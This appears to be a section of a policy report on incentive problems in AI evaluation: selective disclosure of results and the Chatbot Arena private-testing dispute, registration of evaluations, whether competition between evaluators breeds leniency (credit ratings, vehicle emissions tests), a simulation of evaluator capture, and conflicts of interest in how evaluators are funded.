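If users know how many evaluations took place, their suspicion of missing results can lead a developer to publish most of its results even without a disclosure rule. Suppose a developer has scores of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 and publishes only the 80. Users assume that the other four are bad, so the developer does better to reveal the 70 as well. Users then think even worse of the remaining three, so it reveals the 60. This continues until only the lowest score is hidden, and by then users can guess that it is low. Economists call this unravelling. It fails when users don't know the number of evaluations, because a missing result may mean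 only that nobody ran the test.

Users who expect some shopping, but don't know which developers do it, can correct for it only on average. Suppose half of developers commission one evaluation and publish whatever it finds, while the other half pick from five. Users who cannot tell the two groups apart should put the chance that a passed system is unsafe at 31%. The true figure is 18% for the developers with one evaluation and 40% for the shoppers. Because others shop, the developers with one evaluation get less trust than they deserve, which gives them a reason to start shopping themselves.

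### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The fullest public evidence of selective disclosure in AI concerns Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a leaderboard that ranks models by quality rather than safety. In early 2025, many people in the industry treated its ranking as the standard comparison of language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of its "battles", the paired comparisons on which visitors vote, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few large developers were testing many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and could then publish only the version they preferred.

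Singh and colleagues counted the hidden versions by collecting battles between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 versions to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. Academic laboratories had none. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. Meta was also about to release its Llama 4 models, and other developers may have tested as heavily before their own launches.

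Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores, so they showed that Meta had the opportunity to pick the best of 27 versions, but not whether it did so or how much it gained. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was a customised model, optimised for human preference. Arena then added the publicly available version.

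#### How much selection adds

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain from picking the best version by simulating a family of versions with an average score of 1,200. Their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 50 points from testing 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from testing 10 in another. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead about 51%.

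LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how widely the versions' scores are assumed to vary, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. The objection is fair. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from 10 implies about 65. The simulation shows that selection raises the published score but cannot establish by how much.

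Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is true, and the margins for the larger model's two versions also overlap. But a developer exploits such noise when it publishes only the highest of several scores. The experiment shows that luck can move a model past several rivals, although one pair of copies is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

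According to LMArena's own analysis, selection adds only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The advantage fades as new votes come in, because those votes played no part in the selection. If 9,000 more votes arrive after the first 3,000, an 11-point advantage shrinks to about 3 points. The score is still most inflated at launch, when journalists and customers are most likely to look at it.

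LMArena's other defence was that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. Releasing the best of 27 different models may give users a better product, although publishing the luckiest result from 27 identical ones gives them no useful information. Even when the models differ, the ranking compares one developer's best of 27 with another's only attempt. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one in this way. The "best" model here is also the one Arena's voters liked most, so it matters whether users get that version.

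#### Who gets the data

Private tests also show a developer what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. Arena showed some developers' models far more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Testing more versions also brings in more data. When the researchers went from one private version to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

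The data are useful because visitors repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To see what a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena data. They compared the copies with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions.

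| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models need not hold for a model trained on Arena's questions. The experiment is good evidence that the data help a model on questions of this kind, but weak evidence about how many places it would climb on Arena's leaderboard.

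#### The dispute over fairness

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, that large companies submit more because they build more, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that developers may test several versions. A smaller developer reading the earlier policy might well not have known that this was allowed.

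Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena depends on developers to supply models and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Those researchers began the study after noticing that LMArena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. LMArena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Part of the dispute was about how to categorise models. LMArena said open models made up 40.9% of its data and accused the researchers of putting the share at 8.8%, but the researchers' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

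#### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of versions a developer could test at once, for example at three. Arena adopted neither proposal. It first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The rule in its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) covers every model first tested anonymously, but requires only "enough" fresh votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the new "preliminary" tag dates from 18 September 2025.

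Other changes made the ranking easier to check. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing, against 47 that it officially listed as retired. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since superseded, introduced a public list of retired models from June 2025 and promised to start releasing all the votes behind the leaderboard in July. By September, LMArena was promising to share only portions of its data.

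Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy (April 2026) requires a developer that wants a score before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This directly addresses the problem with Llama 4.

Arena's later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still has different rules for public and unreleased models. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test and Arena will release the score. With unreleased models, a developer can test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model at any time. Users can tell from the preliminary tag that anonymous testing took place, but not how many versions the developer tried, because the policy does not require anyone to publish the number.

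Safety evaluations usually lack even the partial correction that Arena gets when thousands of new voters judge a chatbot after its launch. An evaluator's private test of a dangerous ability may never be repeated, and outsiders cannot sample such tests the way Singh and colleagues sampled Arena's battles.

### Making hidden evaluations visible

Developers have good reasons to test privately while building a system. They need to find and fix faults, and a report on a fault they have already fixed may mislead users about the product on sale. At the end of development, they typically have several candidates with different strengths and must choose one. Early results can also reveal product plans or show attackers what to try. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has valid uses. A rule that exposed every early failure could lead developers to commission fewer outside tests, which would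 make their systems less safe.

Registration would preserve much of this privacy while telling users how many evaluations there were. Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator would record the version of the system, the dangers they are testing for, the method and what would count as a pass. They could keep the entry sealed until the system's release to protect commercial secrets. If five evaluations had begun and only one had produced a published result, users would then see this and could treat the four missing results as a bad sign.

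Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials that sponsors did not register before enrolling patients, though many sponsors still report results late or never. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, cite clinical trials and aviation as fields where mandatory disclosure and independent audit stabilise information that private incentives would distort. In their simulation of AI evaluation, a new result replaces a developer's published score on a test only if it is higher. They assume this behaviour and do not test it, but registering evaluations in advance would expose it.

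A developer could get round a register by running an informal trial first and registering only if it goes well. It could also call an evaluation "research", or make a small change to the model and present it as a new system. Registration would work best if evaluators refused to start any work, including pilots, that wasn't registered.

Developers should also disclose evaluations that they ended early. Otherwise a developer can stop each evaluation as soon as the results look bad and truthfully say that its system passed every evaluation that was completed. Some evaluations end early for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled release or a shortage of staff at the evaluator, so the developer and the evaluator should each be free to explain what happened. American listed companies already have to report a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the former auditor, who then states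 publicly whether the company's account is accurate.

Publishing every result gives users the most information, but developers may respond by commissioning fewer evaluations. In the example of the five evaluators, users would still gain if the developer commissioned only one evaluation and had to publish the result, because an unsafe system would pass 20% of the time instead of 67%. But the developer would lose four chances to discover a fault, which could matter more than what users believe.

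A reasonable compromise is to allow private results during development but require publication for the version that the developer releases. An evaluator can publish its conclusion without the details of a dangerous test. A developer could still test 27 release candidates and call 26 of them development, so it should also state how many candidates each evaluator tested. A cap on that number would also help. If luck makes the scores vary in a bell curve, picking the best of 27 adds about 2 standard deviations to the score on average, compared with 0.85 for the best of three.

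Developers and evaluators can also reduce the role of luck. A test with four times as many independent questions has half the random error, which halves what a developer can gain by picking the luckiest score. Better still, once the developer has chosen a version, an evaluator can run a fresh test and publish the result whatever it is. The luck that helped the version get chosen does not carry over to the new test, just as new votes gradually correct a lucky score on Arena.

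None of these measures prevents a developer from choosing an honest evaluator with weak methods. Suppose one evaluator passes unsafe systems 20% of the time and another, equally honest, passes them 50% of the time. A developer that hires only the second can register the evaluation, finish it and publish everything, and an unsafe system will still pass half the time. Users can allow for this only if they know how often each evaluator passes unsafe systems. Evaluators can also see which methods win clients, which may give them a reason to adopt weaker ones.

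## Whether competition between evaluators makes them stricter or more lenient

Each new evaluator gives a developer another chance to find one whose methods rarely turn up problems. But an evaluator without rivals has less reason to do good work, since users cannot compare its findings with anyone else's or go elsewhere. Economists have made serious arguments on both sides, and studies of older markets have found examples of both effects.

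### The two arguments

The case for competition has been more popular in policy debates. *Reputation and competition* (Becker and Milbourn, 2009) quotes the head of the American investment funds' trade body, who told a Senate committee that robust competition was the best way to keep credit ratings reliable. The economist Johannes Hörner gave this view a theoretical basis in 2002 with a model in which firms have reason to protect their reputations because disappointed customers can leave for a competitor. A sole evaluator loses little by being wrong, because users who distrust it have no alternative. When there are several evaluators, one may also find what another missed and publish the fact.

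This argument assumes that several evaluators examine the same thing, that users can tell which of them was right, and that the more accurate one then gets more work. If the developer decides whom to hire, users' admiration for a strict evaluator does little to bring it more work.

The case against competition is that it usually reduces the future profits that, in Klein and Leffler's account, keep a firm honest. Becker and Milbourn add that clients who can easily switch will leave over smaller differences, so firms are more tempted to do whatever attracts them. This argument assumes that clients choose the evaluator and prefer leniency, and that lenient reports often go unnoticed.

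Competition can make an evaluator more lenient by reducing the future profits it risks losing. For example, suppose an evaluator can earn an extra $1 million from one lenient report, with a 30% chance that users find out and it loses all its future profits. If it is the only evaluator, those profits are worth $6 million today, so leniency would lose it $1.8 million on average, more than it would gain. If a second evaluator then takes half the business and fees fall, the first evaluator's future profits are worth only $2.5 million. The average loss from leniency falls to $750,000, so the evaluator does better to be lenient. But if competition also cut the reward for leniency from $1 million to $500,000, the evaluator would still do better to be honest.

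### Certificates that reveal nothing, and users who trust too much

A monopoly evaluator can leave users badly informed without issuing a false report. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows this with a model of a certifier that chooses both its fee and how much it reveals.

In a hypothetical market, sellers have goods worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally common. Only the seller knows what a good is worth, and buyers assume that any good without a certificate is worth $0. If a certifier publishes exact values, it earns most by charging $50. Half the sellers have goods worth more than that and apply, so the certifier earns an average of $25 per seller in the market.

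The certifier can earn almost twice as much by giving every applicant the same certificate. Buyers will pay $50, the average value, for a certified good and nothing for an uncertified one, so every seller is willing to pay a fee of just under $50. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate, even though the certifier has not lied.

A second certifier could then offer to publish exact values for $10. The owner of a good worth $90 would keep $80 by switching, compared with almost nothing before. Once the best sellers have left, the uninformative certificate is worth less, and the next-best sellers have a reason to leave too. Lizzeri showed that competition can lead to full disclosure in this way. But certifiers in the model always keep to their announced rules, and buyers always understand what a certificate means. The model therefore shows how competition can make vague reports more precise,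 but it doesn't cover lenient reports.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which agencies can inflate ratings and some investors take ratings at face value. Agencies weigh the fee for a favourable rating against the damage to their reputation if the investment fails. When more investors are trusting, an inflated rating is worth more to the issuer, so agencies are more tempted to give one. In the model, competition can make the market work worse, partly because issuers can pick the most favourable of several ratings.

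The earlier example can show how trusting users and competition interact. Suppose each 1% of users who take reports at face value lets an evaluator charge $50,000 more for a lenient report, and the other users ignore the report. The expected cost of leniency is still $1.8 million for a sole evaluator and $750,000 for one of two evaluators.

| Users who take reports at face value | Reward for leniency | Sole evaluator | One of two evaluators |
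|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5 million | Honest | Honest |
| 20% | $1 million | Honest | Lenient |
| 40% | $2 million | Lenient | Lenient |

With these numbers, competition changes the evaluator's behaviour only if between 15% and 36% of users are trusting. Below that range a lenient report isn't worth buying, and above it even a monopolist's profits are too small to keep it honest. Teaching users to read reports sceptically could therefore do more good than limiting the number of evaluators.

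### Fitch and the quality of credit ratings

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American corporate debt until the late 1990s. Fitch, an old but much smaller agency, then grew quickly, partly by buying other agencies. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), the published version of their earlier paper, uses this growth to study how the two larger agencies responded to competition.

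A simple comparison of ratings before and after Fitch's growth would have mixed up competition with everything else that changed in the economy. But Fitch grew at different speeds in different industries. Between the first and second halves of the period from 1995 to 2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate and only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. If competition mattered, Moody's and S&P should have changed their ratings more in real estate. Becker and Milbourn worked out Fitch's share in each industry and year from about 1.1 million bond ratings, and then looked at the two larger agencies' ratings in several ways:

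- Ratings rose where Fitch's share rose. A 14-point increase in its share went with a rise of one step, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. After the researchers allowed for companies' finances and for fixed differences between them, the figure was about one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. For individual bonds it was one in 17.
- Ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields, the returns that investors demanded for holding the debt.
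- S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, companies in its riskier "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those in its safer "investment" grades when Fitch's share was low. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

The default figures are more worrying than the higher grades because they show that the ratings lost information. A careful investor could have corrected for every rating rising by one step, but could not have recovered the lost information by adjusting the ratings.

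Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. This suggests that competition didn't look harmful merely because Fitch had grown where default was already hard to predict. Fitch's growth also didn't follow the demand for debt or industry profits. Companies probably weren't hiding bad ratings issued by the larger agencies, Moody's and S&P, because those agencies rated almost all public corporate bonds whether or not the company paid. The researchers concluded that competition had probably weakened the agencies' concern for their reputations.

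Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries, so the original result is less secure than its frequent citation suggests. The evidence on government ratings is also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient, so the larger agencies were not simply copying it.

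The assumption that clients reward high grades has better support. In 2010, Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their scales for American municipal bonds, which raised many ratings although the borrowers were no safer. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* (Beatty, Gillette and colleagues, 2019) found that the change led to larger fees. The recalibration was public, so this isn't evidence that the agencies deceived anyone, but it does suggest that agencies can earn more by giving higher ratings.

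Agencies with less competition may be stricter without being more accurate, because an agency can protect its reputation by being too harsh. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, agencies issued lower corporate ratings but also gave more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. These effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P presumably had more reputation to protect.

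### Vehicle inspections in New York

Car inspections are a simpler case, because almost every driver wants to pass. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million emissions tests that 11,423 garages and other test stations in New York State carried out between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete on price. As in California, they had a reason to be lenient, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs were worth far more than the test fee.

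Bennett and colleagues found that one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Since 7% of cars failed, that means roughly one more pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times this effect, and additional competitors seemed to have an effect up to the fifth or sixth.

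Garages in areas with many competitors might have had better mechanics or tested cleaner cars. To check this, the researchers looked at stations where city governments, universities and utilities tested only their own vehicles. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

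The most informative comparison was between older and newer cars. A mechanic could cheat by wiping a car's record of faults shortly before the test, but this also reset several indicators that showed whether the car had since been driven enough for a proper check. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two of these indicators unset, but newer cars with only one, so cheating was harder with newer cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. A stricter test procedure therefore seems to have removed most of the harm from competition without reducing the number of garages.

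New garages reacted most strongly to competition. With no competitor nearby, they were stricter than established garages, with pass rates about one percentage point lower, but each competitor raised their pass rates roughly four times as much as it raised those of established garages. New garages had good reason to be desperate for customers, since about three-quarters of them stopped testing within two years.

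These results are hard to explain without some cheating, but they come from a market where competition was especially likely to do harm. Garages could not compete on price, and drivers gained almost nothing from an accurate test. The effect of each competitor was also small compared with the cheating under an older type of test, in which earlier researchers estimated that garages passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

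### Who chooses, who pays and what they want

Egan-Jones is a rating agency paid by investors who subscribe to its ratings. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compares S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Xia's explanation is that Egan-Jones's coverage made S&P more concerned about its reputation.

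Unlike Fitch, Egan-Jones could not take a company's fees away from S&P, so S&P gained nothing by giving more generous ratings than Egan-Jones did. But investors could now see when S&P was slow to recognise a problem. One weakness of this evidence is that Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when. If it tended to start covering a company when investors were becoming worried about it, S&P might have paid closer attention anyway.

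Competition also seems to have helped in two other markets that Becker and Milbourn mention. Stock analysts made less biased forecasts when they had more competitors. Institutional investors use these forecasts and pay for them indirectly, and most forecasts prove right or wrong within a year. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, which had previously had a monopoly.

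| Market | Who chose and paid the competing evaluators | What they wanted | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds, when Fitch grew | The companies being rated | High grades | Higher and less informative ratings, though later research disputes this |
| Vehicle emissions tests | Drivers | A pass | More lenient tests |
| Corporate bonds, when Egan-Jones entered | Investors | Early warning of trouble | More informative ratings from S&P |
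| Stock analysis | Investors, indirectly | Accurate forecasts | Less biased forecasts |
| Insurance companies | The insurers being rated | For strong insurers, to stand out from weaker ones | More informative ratings |

Competition helps whoever chooses the evaluator get what they want. An evaluator might earn $7 million from clients who want leniency and $3 million from clients who want accuracy. If it has no competitors, neither group can leave. If competitors appear and half of either group would switch when disappointed, being strict costs the evaluator $3.5 million and being lenient costs it $1.5 million, so competition pushes it towards leniency. If the two incomes were reversed, the same competition would make it stricter.

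The insurance case shows that a company sometimes wants an accurate evaluation even when it is paying for it. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that S&P set higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar grade. Insurers that were stronger than others with the same A.M. Best grade tended to seek a second rating from S&P, much like the owner of the $90 good who leaves Lizzeri's uninformative certifier. A strict evaluator can win business from the best companies, as long as users know it is strict.

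The New York garages show that leniency depends on the rules as well as on who pays. When the rules leave an evaluator little freedom to shade its result, even a client who wants leniency has difficulty buying it.

### Competition among AI evaluators

Many AI evaluators hardly compete, because they test for different things. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed six outside evaluators of large-scale risks as of September 2023. Of these, Palisade Research worked on hacking and on whether models could copy themselves, the RAND Corporation on biological and cyber risks, and Scale AI on factual accuracy and reasoning. The field has grown since then, but evaluators still specialise.

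Specialisation weakens both arguments about competition. A biology laboratory is unlikely to expose a mistake in a test for deception, and a developer can't replace an unfavourable report on deception with a favourable one on biology. But AI evaluation is mostly voluntary. A driver in New York who disliked one garage still had to find another that would pass the car, whereas a developer can drop the test for deception or do it in-house. An AI evaluator can therefore feel pressure to be lenient even if no other organisation does the same work.

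The overlap is greater among leaderboards, several of which rank the same models for the same readers. Even there, competitors can't be relied on to expose each other's mistakes. The study that exposed private testing on Arena came partly from Cohere, a developer, not from another leaderboard. A developer that believes a ranking has treated it unfairly may have a stronger motive to investigate than a rival leaderboard that wants cooperation from the same developers.

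The argument about shrinking profits applies only partly to AI, since non-profits and government institutes do much of the safety work. They don't need to earn a profit from developers, but they still compete for access to models and skilled staff, and non-profits also compete for donations. If a developer can give its limited time and access to whichever non-profit is easiest to work with, competition can encourage leniency even when the developer pays no fee. Donors might instead reward accuracy, or perhaps dramatic findings. No study has yet measured which of these pressures is strongest.

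Because there are so few frontier developers, adding commercial evaluators can also make each one more dependent on a single client. If five developers each bought one evaluation a year at the same price, a single evaluator doing all the work would get 20% of its income from each developer. If there were five evaluators and each served a different developer, each would get 100% of its income from one client. By the simple calculation used earlier for reputation, the chance of exposure needed to keep an evaluator honest would rise from 20% to 100%. This doesn't happen if each developer hires all five evaluators, because each evaluator then has five clients.

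The New York evidence also suggests watching new commercial evaluators closely. A start-up with investors to satisfy and only a few possible clients has some of the same problems as a new garage. But it can win work honestly by competing on price, speed or technical skill, which the garages largely could not do. Developers also have more use for an accurate result than drivers do.

Adding evaluators that developers choose and pay would therefore be more likely to increase leniency than adding evaluators that work for insurers, governments or customers who bear the losses from a mistake. A government institute that tests the same model as a commercial evaluator might affect that evaluator as Egan-Jones affected S&P. The institute would not take fees away from the commercial evaluator, but users could compare the two sets of findings. Developers with unusually good safety practices might also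 seek out strict evaluators, as strong insurers did, if users could tell which evaluators were strict. These predictions come from theory and other industries, and nobody has yet tested them on AI evaluators.

### A simulation of evaluator capture

Dave and colleagues simulated a related problem, evaluator capture, in which an evaluator's results become less trustworthy because it depends on revenue from developers. In their simulation, six fictional developers compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds. The simulation also includes one evaluator, a regulator, funders and the media. The researchers compared an ordinary evaluator with one that was a company earning money from the developers.

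In the company version, developers could pay for up to ten attempts at a benchmark each round and keep the best score. Developers who paid also learned early what would score well on new benchmarks, and those with rich parent companies had extra money for more attempts.

Dave and colleagues ran the comparison in two modes. In one, fixed rules determined what everyone did. In the other, language models decided for the developers, funders and regulator. The researchers measured how concentrated the developers' market became by adding the squares of their market shares. This index is about 0.17 for six equal developers and 1 for a monopoly.

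Capture raised the index by an average of 0.041 over 30 runs with fixed rules, but lowered it by 0.019 and 0.039 in the two runs with language models. In both language-model runs, capture also slightly widened the gap between developers' published scores and their customers' satisfaction. One developer, Apex, gained about eight percentage points of market share while spending a smaller part of its budget on safety.

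These results don't establish how capture affects concentration. Even the result from 30 runs could easily be due to chance, since a difference that large would appear about one time in five if capture had no effect. Two runs are far weaker evidence, because they would agree half the time if capture had no effect and each run were equally likely to show higher or lower concentration.

The index also varies widely for reasons unrelated to capture. In three runs of the simulation's standard version, with the same language model but different random events, it was 0.29, 0.41 and 0.53. An average change of 0.029 is small by comparison. Dave and colleagues gave both modes the same random events, which removes some of this variation, but language models can still answer differently each time. They describe the difference between the modes as only suggestive.

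The simulation has only one evaluator, and users' trust in it does not depend on its past accuracy. More runs could therefore show whether capture affects the developers' market, but not how competition affects evaluators. To study competition, the researchers would have to add a second evaluator, let both build track records, and vary whether developers or users choose between them.

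## Who pays evaluators and what counts as independence

If competition helps whoever chooses the evaluator, users need to know who makes that choice, who pays, and what else connects the evaluator to the developer. An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not in others. Faculty and METR, which are both sending staff to work inside Anthropic, are independent in different ways. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, and NPR reports that Faculty's owner, Accenture, also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to companies. METR takes no payment, but it disclosed in one report that it worked out of a research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and that some people directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with developers' employees.

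### Ties that can bias a report

A developer that owned an evaluator could replace the evaluator's managers after a harsh report. Disclosing the ownership would warn users, but they still wouldn't know what an independent evaluator would have written. Conflicted staff couldn't step aside either, because everyone at the evaluator would work for the same owner. Banning such ownership is therefore the only real remedy. If a rival developer owned the evaluator, staff would instead be under pressure to write harsher reports.

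An evaluator can earn as much from a developer's other business as from evaluating it, as Arthur Andersen did when it audited Enron. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore calls for embedded evaluators (those whose staff work inside a developer) to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools seems to break this rule, unless "significant" means significant to Accenture, which is so large that almost any one client is a small part of its business. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict.

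An evaluator's staff can also own shares in the developers they test. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some people with the right skills will come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their shares for some time. The evaluator can assign the work to colleagues without shares and require those who own shares to sell them once they are free to.

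A harsh report can easily cost an evaluator more through a lost job prospect than through a fall in share value. Suppose an employee of an evaluation organisation owns $2 million of a developer's shares, and a harsh report would lower their value by 0.5%. She would lose $10,000. Her colleague owns no shares but earns $200,000 and hopes for a job at the developer that pays $800,000. If a harsh report would reduce his chance of getting it by ten percentage points, it would cost him $60,000 a year on average. The organisation can require staff to report job talks with a developer and withdraw from work on that company. It can also bar them from joining a developer for a year after evaluating it. Requiring staff to disclose that they hope for such a job is impractical, because almost anyone in the field might one day apply to a developer.

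The effect of a past job is harder to predict. A former employee may be loyal to old colleagues or angry with them, and probably knows better than anyone where to look for problems. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on the British government's AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers. Banning everyone who recently worked for a developer could exclude many qualified testers. Suppose 50 people can competently attack a developer's monitoring system, and 35 of them worked for a frontier developer in the past four years, including ten for the one under test. Banning all 35 would leave 15 testers, while banning only the ten would leave 40, although 25 of those have worked for rivals.

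Friendships and shared offices are even harder to regulate. An evaluator can reasonably bar staff from testing a spouse's employer, but it can't do much about friendships in a field of a few dozen organisations. Testers may unintentionally give people they know the benefit of the doubt. Disclosure is the only practical remedy for most of these ties.

Disclosure is a weak remedy, though, because users rarely know how much to discount a report. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers exaggerated more when participants knew about this incentive, and participants did not discount the advice enough to offset this. The advisers in this short game had no professional reputation to protect,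 so the effect may be smaller among evaluators.

### Who can punish a harsh report

Every source of money gives someone the power to punish an evaluator, but the people with that power differ in what they want.

| Who pays | Who can punish a harsh report | How |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Hires someone else next time |
| Users | Subscribers | Cancel, if the report is bad for them too |
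| Government | Ministers and legislators | Cut the budget or replace the director |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Do not renew their grants |
| A pooled fund, with several contributors | The fund's managers, or the contributors together | Give the evaluator less work, or shrink the fund |

When the developer pays, the evaluator's income depends on the party with the most to lose from a harsh report. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Scholl argues that auditors competing for developers' business will always put speed and low cost ahead of safety. Besides the rating agencies, he cites the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, who paid a fine of just $745,000. He adds that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. "Always" is too strong, since developers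 sometimes want accurate results. Scholl is also criticising a specific proposal, in which the government licenses several private verifiers and the developer needs a certificate from only one. His objection would be weaker if someone other than the developer chose the verifier.

#### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer that pays for a test can also gain control over it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It said its agreement had prevented it from disclosing this earlier. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and Epoch later acknowledged that it should have negotiated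 harder for the right to tell them.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check whether it had. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But readers of Epoch's first announcement could not consider the possibility, because they didn't know a developer was involved.

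In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI's own figure was 25%, but the two tests used different versions of the model, amounts of computation and sets of problems, so the gap does not prove that anything improper happened. Epoch could easily have announced the funding at launch, which would have let readers treat OpenAI's figure with appropriate caution.

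#### Users, governments and donors

Users who pay usually want accuracy, as Egan-Jones's subscribers did, but they have trouble sharing the cost. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $2 million and 1,000 hospitals would each gain $5,000 from reading it. Together they would gain $5 million, but each hospital does best if the other 999 pay. The evaluator can restrict the report to paying subscribers, but then the public never sees it. A company that has already built its products around a model may also prefer a reassuring report.

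A government institute does not need a developer's fees, but ministers may want their country's AI companies to grow, and government departments may be customers of those companies. The institute could then lose its budget or its director over a harsh report, and outsiders might mistake this for an ordinary reorganisation. A fixed budget for several years would make this punishment harder.

Donations let an evaluator turn down developers' money altogether. METR took no payment for its post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI had no fee to withhold if it disliked the findings. But according to NPR, METR disclosed that its free use of developers' computing power and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Donations could replace the free computing power but could not buy access to unreleased models.

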